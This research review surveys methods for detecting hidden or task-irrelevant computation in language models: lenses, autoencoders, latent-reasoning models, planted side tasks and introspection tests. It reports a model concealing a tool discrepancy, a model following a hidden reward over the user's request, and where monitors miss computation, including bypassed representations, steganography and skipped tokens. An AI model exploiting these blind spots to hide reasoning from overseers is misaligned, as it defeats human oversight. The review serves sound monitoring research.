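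Brauer and colleagues provide good evidence that the models computed specific values at the dots and that the answer depended on them. But every value the researchers looked for was a step towards the requested answer, so none of this computation was task-irrelevant. Their scoring also could not have identified a side task. On the equations, when the expected value wasn't the top number, the top number was unrelated to the problem about 5% of the time, and the researchers counted these cases as misses. The unrelated numbers were probably noise, but numbers from a side calculation would have looked the same.

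### An outside check on the Jacobian lens

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude's hidden states, because Claude's weights are not public. But Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and Brauer and colleagues fitted one to DeepSeek V3. For both atomic numbers and their sum, the J-lens was most accurate at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, and its accuracy was within two points of the logit lens's. This confirms the readings but gives no reason to prefer the J-lens. The check isn't fully independent, because Samuel Marks, one of the three researchers on Brauer's team, works at Anthropic.

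The J-lens also had little chance to do better on this test. All three peaks were more than 80% of the way up the network, and the Claude researchers had already reported that the two lenses converge in the last layers. The researchers claim the J-lens does better in earlier layers, but comparing peaks can't confirm or rule that out.

Brauer has also criticized how the J-lens works by default. On DeepSeek V3, a J-lens that targets the final layer raised the scores of all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. A researcher who saw numbers in those layers could easily mistake them for evidence of a calculation. Ranking the numbers only against one another, as Brauer and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the researcher must already suspect that the hidden content is a number.

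### Descriptions in sentences

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state *h* in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Its attempt is ĥ, and training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

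loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the share is 0.7. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The idea is that a description must contain most of the information in a hidden state if it is enough to rebuild that state.

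The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. This would be steganography in a tool meant to expose hidden reasoning. To prevent it, the researchers first train the verbalizer to summarize the preceding text, and they add a penalty that helps keep its later descriptions readable. In a version of the paraphrase test, rewording the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code.

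One of their examples is fairly close to task-irrelevant computation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, though nobody had asked it to guess the user's native language. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language, which supports the explanation independently of the descriptions.

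In another example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do some arithmetic with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that it had already worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces how internal features influence one another supported this. The user had asked for the tool to do the arithmetic, so the model's internal calculation was arguably extra work, but it determined the answer the model reported.

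The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the new line ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house". This is weak evidence, because a vector built from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, even though the edit didn't mention them.

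The descriptions contain many invented details. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Further training did not make false claims less common.

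All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. The claims an overseer cares about describe what the model was thinking, and there is usually nothing to compare them with. They could be more or less reliable than claims about the input.

Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about a hidden state. Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. An overseer could ask the oracle whether the model that produced the hidden state is working on a second problem. But researchers can train the oracle only on questions whose answers they know, such as what a system prompt contains, so the overseer would have to trust it on questions quite unlike those it was trained on.

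Another weakness of both methods is that the decoder can make its own inferences. A capable decoder might well infer "spider" from a hidden state that contains only "webs" and "legs", even if the original model never did. Sonnet's ability to name atomic numbers missing from its list is a mild case of this. A lens is less expressive, but it is a fixed matrix, so the only knowledge it can add is what that matrix encodes.

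### What the readouts miss

A lens returns single tokens, so its output can be hard to interpret when a concept has no one-token name. For example, "prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears in the J-lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. More abstract ideas may be spread over many words or match none.

A list of concepts also doesn't show how they combine. If it contained "user", "password" and "hide", the model might be hiding the user's password from someone else or hiding a password from the user. That difference could matter more than the words when judging whether a computation belongs to the task.

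A specific word can also mislead, because it may mean only that the model has a general topic in mind. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With long lists from one category, it showed nearly the whole category, including words the model had not yet reached. When the words in the list were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words already read at any one position, and just one or two at any single layer, so it could easily miss a stray thought.

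At some positions, nobody can make sense of the J-lens's top words. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the Claude researchers don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it.

The most serious gap is computation that bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When they asked Claude for the line length instead, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. Results were similar across 11 passages.

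The researchers call such processing automatic and suggest that a harmful habit might also become automatic if training reinforced it enough. They can't predict which computations will pass through the J-space. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing nothing besides its task, especially if the model often did that extra work in training.

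## Models built to reason in vectors instead of words

An ordinary language model can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. Some newer designs remove this restriction, so a model can work through a long calculation without producing any text, a process researchers call latent reasoning.

### Two ways to add steps without text

Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, comes from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the reasoning. It takes the hidden state after the last layer and, instead of converting it into a token, feeds it back in as the input at the next position, as if it were a word. After a fixed number of these vector steps, often six, a second marker ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. If *h* is the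 hidden state after the last layer at step *t*, and *e* is the input at the next step, then

e(t+1) = g(h(t))

In Coconut, *g* leaves the vector unchanged. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the vector never has to be reduced to one word, so it could in principle hold several possible next steps at once.

Coconut learns from worked solutions. Training starts with the full written steps and replaces them with vectors one stage at a time. *CODI* (2025) uses distillation instead, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here a single network plays both parts. As the teacher, it writes out the steps. As the student, it uses vectors and writes only the answer. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

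loss = α · teacher + β · student + γ · distillation

The distillation term pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. CODI also passes each vector through a small trained network, its version of *g*, before feeding it back.

Each vector step adds one full pass through the layers. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 12 layers, so six vectors lengthen the longest chain of dependent layers before the answer from 12 to 84 without leaving any record in text.

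A recurrent-depth, or looped, model instead runs the same block of layers several times before each token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes one such model, Huginn-3.5B, which can run its shared block up to 50 times. A four-layer block run 50 times would apply 200 layers in sequence before each token. Loops also leave less for an observer to notice. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that Coconut's vectors take up positions in the context and loops don't. Training a looped model doesn't require worked solutions, according to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025).

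### A calculation with known steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested CODI on a calculation in which they knew every intermediate value. They trained a very small model, with three layers and six vector steps, to update a number repeatedly and keep only the remainder after dividing by 50:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

If the inputs are 3, 7 and 4, then s₁ is 3, s₂ is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 39, the remainder when 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 is divided by 50. The model has to work out only one intermediate value, 22.

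The logit lens gave the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vector steps, and a linear probe identified it almost perfectly. The last input was largely unreadable in the vectors but appeared at the position where the model writes its answer. When Liang and Pan changed the last input, restoring the original hidden states at the vector steps never repaired the answer, but restoring them at the answer position could repair it completely. So the model computes 22 in the vectors, copies the 4 directly from the prompt, and combines them only at the end.

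To find out which vectors matter, Liang and Pan paired prompts that had the same last input but different values of s₂. For example, the inputs 5, 2 and 4 give 11 and then 45. If a hidden state carries s₂ to the answer, copying it from this run into the first one should change 39 to 45. In a separate test, they let the answer position read only one of the markers and vectors at a time. The table gives percentages, with a dash where they report no exact figure.

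| Position | Swap produces the other prompt's answer | Accuracy when the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Vector 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Vector 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Vector 3 | – | 94 |
| Vector 4 | – | 80 |
| Vector 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Vector 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Closing marker | 0 | 4 |

A probe can read s₂ at the sixth vector, but swapping that vector has no effect. When the model has only that vector to read, it still gets 28% of the answers right, compared with about 2% for guessing. The late vectors apparently hold spare copies that have little influence while the earlier ones are available. The answer position gets almost nothing directly from the opening marker, but a swap at the marker changes nearly everything that follows, because s₂ first forms there and then passes into the vectors.

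On longer chains the model skips steps. With three updates, both intermediate values appeared in most training runs, s₂ early in the vectors and s₃ near the end. With four or more, the lens usually showed only the last value before the answer, or sometimes the last two. In a chain of five updates, s₄ appeared in the early vectors and s₅ in the late ones, with no sign of s₂ or s₃. Adding vectors didn't help; Liang and Pan tried between 1 and 20 on chains of 31 updates and saw much the same pattern.

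The shortcut works because 50 is not prime. For example, multiplying by 25 and adding 1 gives a remainder of 1 if the previous value was even and 26 if it was odd, so earlier steps affect the result only through whether that value was even or odd. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses some information about the previous value. The chance that five updates in a row lose nothing is about 1%, so a model can often do well by tracking only the last few updates.

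With a prime modulus such as 41, no update erases anything. The late values then disappeared from the vectors too, and accuracy fell sharply. On sequences of up to 32 inputs, CODI scored 91% with a modulus of 48 and 44% with 50, but only 9% with 41. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% with 41. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task built from arbitrary lookup tables, so it isn't specific to remainders.

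How readable the vectors are also depends on training. The late values stayed readable when Liang and Pan removed the distillation term, but not when they also removed the teacher's written steps. A model trained to reason in vectors without any written steps might therefore be much harder to read.

### Removing or swapping the vectors

A side task could run in a vector that the answer doesn't need without reducing the model's accuracy, though an unneeded vector is not evidence of a side task. Several studies from 2026 tested how many vectors are unneeded. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the vectors from models based on GPT-2. They tested the models on school maths problems and on graph questions, which list rules such as "Every dax is a wug" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. One control went through the same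 training stages as Coconut but used learned tokens in place of vectors fed back from the last layer. Another was a version of Coconut that sometimes trained on stages out of order. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Graph questions | Vectors removed | School maths | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
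| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The standard Coconut and CODI models did just as well on the graph questions without vectors. They did much worse on maths without vectors, though the model with mixed stages improved.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any vectors for logic questions, while models with written reasoning needed 47–98% of that reasoning. They then trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in writing, or after reasoning in vectors. On the logic questions, answering immediately was as accurate as using Coconut's vectors and within 0.4 points of using CODI's. The vectors' apparent advantage in earlier comparisons therefore probably came from training on worked solutions.

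Pretraining may encourage models to find an easier route to the answer than using their vectors. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that removing the vectors from four Coconut models, which had been pretrained and then fine-tuned, lowered accuracy on graph questions by at most one point. In one of these models, a lens showed the final answer dominating from the first vector onwards, as if the model had found it while reading the question and then copied it along. A two-layer model trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task did learn to depend on its vectors, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them.

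Removing the vectors can also mislead because, as Aswal and colleagues point out, a model may have more than one route to an answer. It might use the vectors when they are present but still reach the answer without them. To check, they restored the original hidden states in runs with a changed prompt. On the graph questions, restoring the vectors recovered none of the original output, which is fairly good evidence that those vectors were unused. On maths, restoring all of them together recovered much of it.

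Testing one vector at a time probably understates how much a model relies on its vectors as a whole, given the spare copies that Liang and Pan found. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a single vector to zero and counted how many answers changed. On common-sense questions, mostly fewer than 10% changed, while on maths 10–20% or more changed for several models.

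Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, replaced all of a model's reasoning on a question with its reasoning on a near-identical one. They changed one number in a maths question to make a twin with a different answer, then gave the model the original question with the twin's reasoning. The model gave the twin's answer in 97% of cases with written reasoning, 32% with CODI and 7% with Coconut. Some of that gap may be because the models couldn't solve some of the twins. For an early version of FLaRe, Ouali and colleagues' own vector-based model, the figure rose from 40% to 91% when they counted only pairs in which the model had answered both questions correctly.

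The problem also occurs in models that reason about images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that do this in vectors and found, for each one, at least one uninformative replacement for the vectors that left accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Judging relevance without written reasoning

Hint tests and paraphrase tests need written reasoning, so they don't work on a model that writes only its answer. Testers can still shorten the sequence of vectors or swap vectors, but this shows only whether the answer depends on them. To judge whether a computation was relevant to the task, testers have to examine the hidden states and the output.

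The hidden states can be quite informative for simple arithmetic. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's vectors, read through the lens, gave 30, then 40, then 70. Across the models they tested, they found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems when they let numbers from the question fill gaps. They found solutions to other problems only 2–8% of the time, so the matches weren't just due to the lens producing many numbers.

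Even so, a readable intermediate step may not come from the vector feedback. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in their control without feedback than in CODI. The same control reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence that Coconut searches several paths at once. A tester who sees such a pattern in a suspicious model would need to check whether it also appears in a similar model that lacks the supposed mechanism.

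Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a procedure for cases where the tester doesn't know the solution:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each vector as the result of a step.
2. Find an operation on earlier results or numbers in the prompt that would produce it.
3. Change one of those numbers in the prompt and check whether the reading changes to match. If 30 is 10 × 3, a fourth crossword should turn it into 40.
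4. Start from the answer and work backwards, keeping only the steps that lead to it.

For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this gave a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% when it had to pass all three. A larger Coconut model scored up to 49 points lower.

A sum unrelated to the question, done as a side task, could pass the first three steps of the procedure, but the last step would discard it because its result would not lead to the answer. Listing what the last step discards would be a simple way to look for such sums, though it would find only arithmetic on numbers that the lens can read.

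Another approach is to train a decoder along with the model. FLaRe's decoder turns the model's vectors back into written working. For nearly half the questions, this working contained every expected intermediate result in the right order. But the decoder learned only from worked solutions, so it would presumably write a solution even if the vectors also held something else.

Looped models have no separate vector positions to remove or swap. A tester could apply a lens after each loop, but Liang and Pan cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues that found inconsistencies when probing looped transformers.

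### What is known about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. In Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) refers to reports that the technique is recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

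OpenAI disputes The Information's report and denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer, according to the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor. According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

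OpenAI and its critics agree that Astra shows less of its reasoning but disagree about why. Looped layers could explain the large gain in silent reasoning that the UK AI Security Institute measured in Astra, but so could better pretraining. Outside researchers can't settle the question by inspecting the layers, because OpenAI has not published Astra's weights.

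## Checking the methods on a known side task

When a lens shows an unexpected word inside a deployed model, researchers can't check it against what the model was actually computing. They therefore give a model a known side task and count how often a detector finds it in the hidden states. They also run the detector without a side task to count false alarms. A detector that fails when the experimenter knows what to look for is unlikely to do better on a model whose extra work is unknown.

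With a planted task, though, the experimenter knows what the prompt asked for but not whether the model did it. If a detector finds nothing, it may have missed the side task, or the model may have ignored the instruction.

### Copying a sentence while thinking of fruit

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To get a vector for the word, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. While the models wrote the sentence, their hidden states resembled this vector more when they were told to think about aquariums than when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

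Part of this effect may be trivial. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads pick up earlier words fairly indiscriminately, so any word in the prompt would show up at later positions. That would explain why "aquariums" is present at all, but not why the instruction makes a difference.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version that is harder to explain as leakage. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near the top. Words about the activity itself, such as "imagine" and "thinking", appeared in somewhat earlier layers. "Orange" was not in the prompt, although it is obviously associated with words that were. Leakage explains the 3² − 2 version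 even less well, because the model had to calculate the "nine" and "seven" that the lens showed.

To measure this over many trials, the researchers compared three conditions. In the focus condition, they told the model to concentrate on something while it wrote. In the ignore condition, they told it that the same thing was irrelevant to the task. In the third condition, they gave no such instruction. A trial counted as a hit if the target word ranked first at any layer on any copied token. This rule is lenient, because with 25 layers and about ten tokens, the word had about 250 chances to rank first. But without an instruction the hit rate was close to zero, so copying alone almost never produced a false alarm.

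The target appeared in a substantial share of trials with the focus instruction, and that share tended to rise with model size. It appeared much less often with the ignore instruction, but still more often than with no instruction.

### The effect of a bare mention

The near-zero baseline came from prompts that didn't mention the target, so it doesn't rule out that a mention alone is enough to bring the target up. In an appendix, the researchers added prompts that named the target without telling the model to do anything about it. In the fruit and arithmetic versions, this brought up the target on most trials, and telling the model to focus raised the rate only modestly. Telling it "whatever you do, do not think about X" produced about the same rate as a bare mention. Describing the target as irrelevant reduced the rate well below that level in every model.

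When "orange" appears in the readout during copying, the concept is probably active, but the model may not be performing any task that involves it. If an overseer saw "lawsuit" in the readout while a model was formatting a spreadsheet, the first thing to check would be whether an earlier message had mentioned a lawsuit.

If the prompts mentioned the arithmetic expression but not its value, the model was evaluating sums without being asked to. That would be a better example of task-irrelevant computation than the side tasks, which the prompt requests.

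Wording mattered even more in a version where the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. After a 40-character line, the lens gave "forty" in the middle layers, along with near misses such as 39 and 41. For Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on how the instruction was phrased. A tester who tried only the worst phrasing might have concluded that the model couldn't count silently, or that the lens couldn't detect the counting.

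### Other detectors and other models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying task on 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied one of 50 neutral sentences while thinking about a concept such as bread, and the researchers discarded trials with inaccurate copies. They also tried four kinds of detector on some of these models, giving the detectors hidden states from the copied sentence but not from the instruction.

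Probes did best. With a false alarm rate of 1% on trials without an instruction, they flagged nearly every side task in most of the nine models tested, except on the two newest architectures. The J-lens ranked the concept among its top ten words in 76–99% of trials for nine of 13 models, and did worse on the other four. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in sentences, mentioned the concept in only 32% of trials on Gemma 3 27B. When models were told not to think about the concept, all the detectors mostly missed it, so mentioning a concept was usually not enough to trigger them in these models.

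Probes and the J-lens would probably do worse in real monitoring than they did in this test. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept and read each concept at the layer where it was easiest to detect. An overseer looking for an unknown side task couldn't do either. The autoencoder had no such help, which may partly explain why it did so much worse. Another possible reason is that its descriptions have to cover everything in the hidden state, including the sentence the model is copying.

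The concept was strongest at punctuation and at words like "the", and in the deeper half of the network. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that a model has spare capacity at such tokens because they carry little information of their own. If so, a monitor that skips punctuation to save computing time would miss the tokens where a side task is easiest to detect.

The effect of model size seen in Claude did not hold in other models. Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures of how well a model controls its hidden states on instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and weakest models in the set, scored highest. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found less control overall. When the sentence was fixed, only three of ten models significantly shifted their hidden states. How readily a model takes up a planted side task appears to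 depend a good deal on the set-up.

Copying is easy, so Kowalski and colleagues also tried a harder main task on Gemma 3 27B, factoring the derivative of a polynomial. Its accuracy ranged from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. The requested concept remained detectable at most levels, although the signal weakened slightly and was no longer clearly above zero on the hardest problems. At every level, the model was as accurate with the side task as without it, so there was no drop in accuracy, the obvious behavioural sign of extra work. However, thinking about bread takes little work, and a side task with several steps might interfere more.

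One experiment on Claude suggests a way that probes could fail. Researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The J-lens score for "python" rose by several standard deviations, but the reading from a probe for real Python code barely changed. The researchers had removed the part of this probe that overlaps with the J-space. Real Python, or its equivalent in three similar tests, moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. An ordinary probe keeps the overlapping part, so it might still detect imagined Python. But anyone who trains a probe on real examples of something should also test it on a model that is only thinking about that thing.

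### Two side tasks at once

The Claude researchers also tested whether the lens would show two side tasks at once. When the model had to hold citrus fruits and farm animals in mind while copying, words for both could appear at the same token. At tokens where one concept was among the top ten words, the other was too with a probability of 0.46. To estimate this probability if the concepts did not affect each other, the researchers paired readings from separate prompts, each with one of the instructions, and got 0.53. The two concepts therefore seem not to have interfered much.

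When the model had to think about fruit and do a sum in the same prompt, the fruit and the answer to the sum rarely appeared at the same token. The probability that they shared a token was 0.09, compared with 0.29 when the tasks were in separate prompts. In one example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when the sum was the only side task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about fruit.

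A reading at one token could therefore easily miss a calculation that appears two tokens later, so a monitor should cover the whole response. The competition also suggests testing a model by giving it a silent sum and checking whether it does worse than usual. If it does, something else might be using the same capacity. But a difficult main task could have the same effect, so the test would need a comparison with a model known to be doing nothing else.

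### A rule applied during multiplication

Baherwani and colleagues tested side tasks by checking the model's answers rather than its hidden states. A system prompt told the model to multiply two four-digit numbers, but to write "N/A" if the product satisfied a certain rule. The table gives the percentage of problems whose product satisfied the rule on which the model wrote "N/A", with and without filler tokens before the answer.

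| Rule | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is odd | 33.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Dividing the product by 3 leaves 2 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Dividing 4 times the product by 7 leaves 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Opus 4.5 applied the easiest rule more often with filler, with no loss of accuracy on the remaining multiplications. The gains on the harder rules were too small to be significant. Baherwani and colleagues take the result for the easiest rule as evidence that a model can use filler to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task.

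Calling the rule "hidden" is an overstatement, because the rule is in the prompt and readers can see whether the model wrote "N/A" in its answer. Only the model's working is missing from the text.

The model also doesn't need to work out the product to apply the rule. A product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so for 4,823 × 1,957 the model only needs to check the last digits, 3 and 7. The rule about dividing by 3 also has a shortcut. The two numbers leave remainders of 2 and 1, and 2 × 1 = 2, so this product qualifies. The hardest rule is equivalent to the product leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. This also follows from the remainders of the two numbers, though few people could find those at a glance.

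Opus 4.5 can multiply four-digit numbers, so checking two final digits should be trivial for it, yet it applied the easiest rule only a third of the time without filler. Perhaps it often disregarded the rule, and filler made it more likely to comply. The results for Qwen3-235B fit this explanation even better. It never wrote "N/A" without filler, but with filler it almost always did when the product was odd, which looks more like starting to follow the instruction than gaining room to compute. Its accuracy on the other multiplications also fell, from 69.4% to 52.1%. One could test this explanation by asking the model only whether the product is odd, without filler. Correct answers would show that lack of room to compute was not the problem.

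### A solution underneath small talk

Another set of experiments tested more directly whether a model can work on one task while writing about another. In a setup called Simple Talk, the researchers asked models to chat about a simple topic and then immediately answer an unrelated maths problem. If a model did better this way than when it answered without chatting first, it might have been working on the problem while it chatted.

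They first tried this informally with one problem about apples and oranges, whose answer is 50. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly all the probability to 40 when it answered at once, but gave more to the right answer after chatting about the Moon. GPT-4o also improved, while DeepSeek V3 did worse. A single problem is very little evidence, and the chat might have helped in the same ways as any other filler.

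In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to chat while solving a pair of linear equations. Alongside it, they trained a second network, the translator, to turn the model's last-layer hidden states during the chat into a written solution. The chat contained nothing about the equations, but the translator produced step-by-step solutions that were almost right, always with at least one error. In one case, it wrote 48 / 6 = −2, which gave the correct final answer even though 48 / 6 is 8.

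That slip suggests that the model already had the answer and that the steps leading up to it were partly unnecessary. Activation patching supported this. The researchers replaced hidden states at the equations with those from the original, untrained model. When they replaced all of them except the one at the line break after the equations, the translator still produced a solution, though with muddled numbers. When they replaced only the one at the line break, the translator no longer produced a coherent solution. The model had therefore done the important computation before it began to chat, and later positions only copied the result. The researchers tried to train the model further to do the calculation during the chat, but this damaged its ability to chat, and patching still gave the same result.

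A reader objected that the experiment showed only a model solving two equations in one forward pass, which is normal behaviour. The researchers largely agreed about where the calculation happened, but maintained that the hidden states during the chat could still carry information that served a different purpose from the visible text. That seems right, but it is weaker than the claim they had hoped to test. The translator, like other trained decoders, may also have supplied some of the steps itself.

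The same doubt applies to Claude's arithmetic during the copying task. The lens showed "nine" in earlier layers than "seven" at the same token, which could mean that Claude was calculating 3² − 2 as it copied. The same pattern could also appear if Claude had already evaluated the expression when it read the prompt, with "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in higher ones, and attention then copied each value across at its own layer. Replacing the hidden states at the expression, as the Simple Talk researchers did with their equations, would help to decide between these explanations. A stored result may matter as much to an overseer as a fresh one if the model goes on to use it, but it does not show that the model can keep working on a second problem while it writes.

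### Asking the model

The easiest detection method is to ask the model what it was thinking. Planted side tasks can't test this method, because the model can repeat the instruction in its prompt. Lindsey avoided this problem by adding a concept's vector directly to the model's hidden states, so that nothing in the text revealed the concept. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it might have guessed from its own words that there had been one.

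At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injected vectors didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result. But the result depended on explaining the set-up. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, and two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

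Other researchers have found a similar pattern of missed injections and few false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. They found the ability mostly in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something had happened but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An overseer might use such a self-report as a reason to look more closely, but would not learn from it what to look for.

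Self-reports may also miss the same computations that the J-lens misses. The Claude researchers asked the model to think of a sport, or an item from another category, and then name it. Meanwhile, they swapped in one part of a different item's vector, either the J-space part, which typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, or the remainder. Swapping in the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials. The remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and in none when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. Experiments with injected thoughts gave a similar result. If a computation bypasses the J-space, as Claude's tracking of line lengths apparently did, the model probably can't report it either.

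An attempt to repeat this on Llama 3.3 70B gave a less clear result. At one setting for the size of the J-space, the model named the J-space part of an injected concept 80% of the time and never named the remainder, while a natural language autoencoder named both. At a much smaller setting, the model instead named the remainder about half the time and never named the J-space part. The experimenter chose the larger size after comparing several, so the division between what the model can and can't report may partly reflect that choice. Still, the autoencoder could read content that the model denied having, which is encouraging.

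In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the more basic objection that a model might merely detect that something about a trial is odd, without examining its hidden states at all. In an added condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its hidden states alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Given the options of a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the first two.

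The same researchers re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to define the internal measurement, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the most common label. The original success could therefore have come from understanding the text. These results don't rule out better introspection in Claude, whose hidden states outside researchers can't alter, but they mean that a correct self-report is weak evidence of self-examination.

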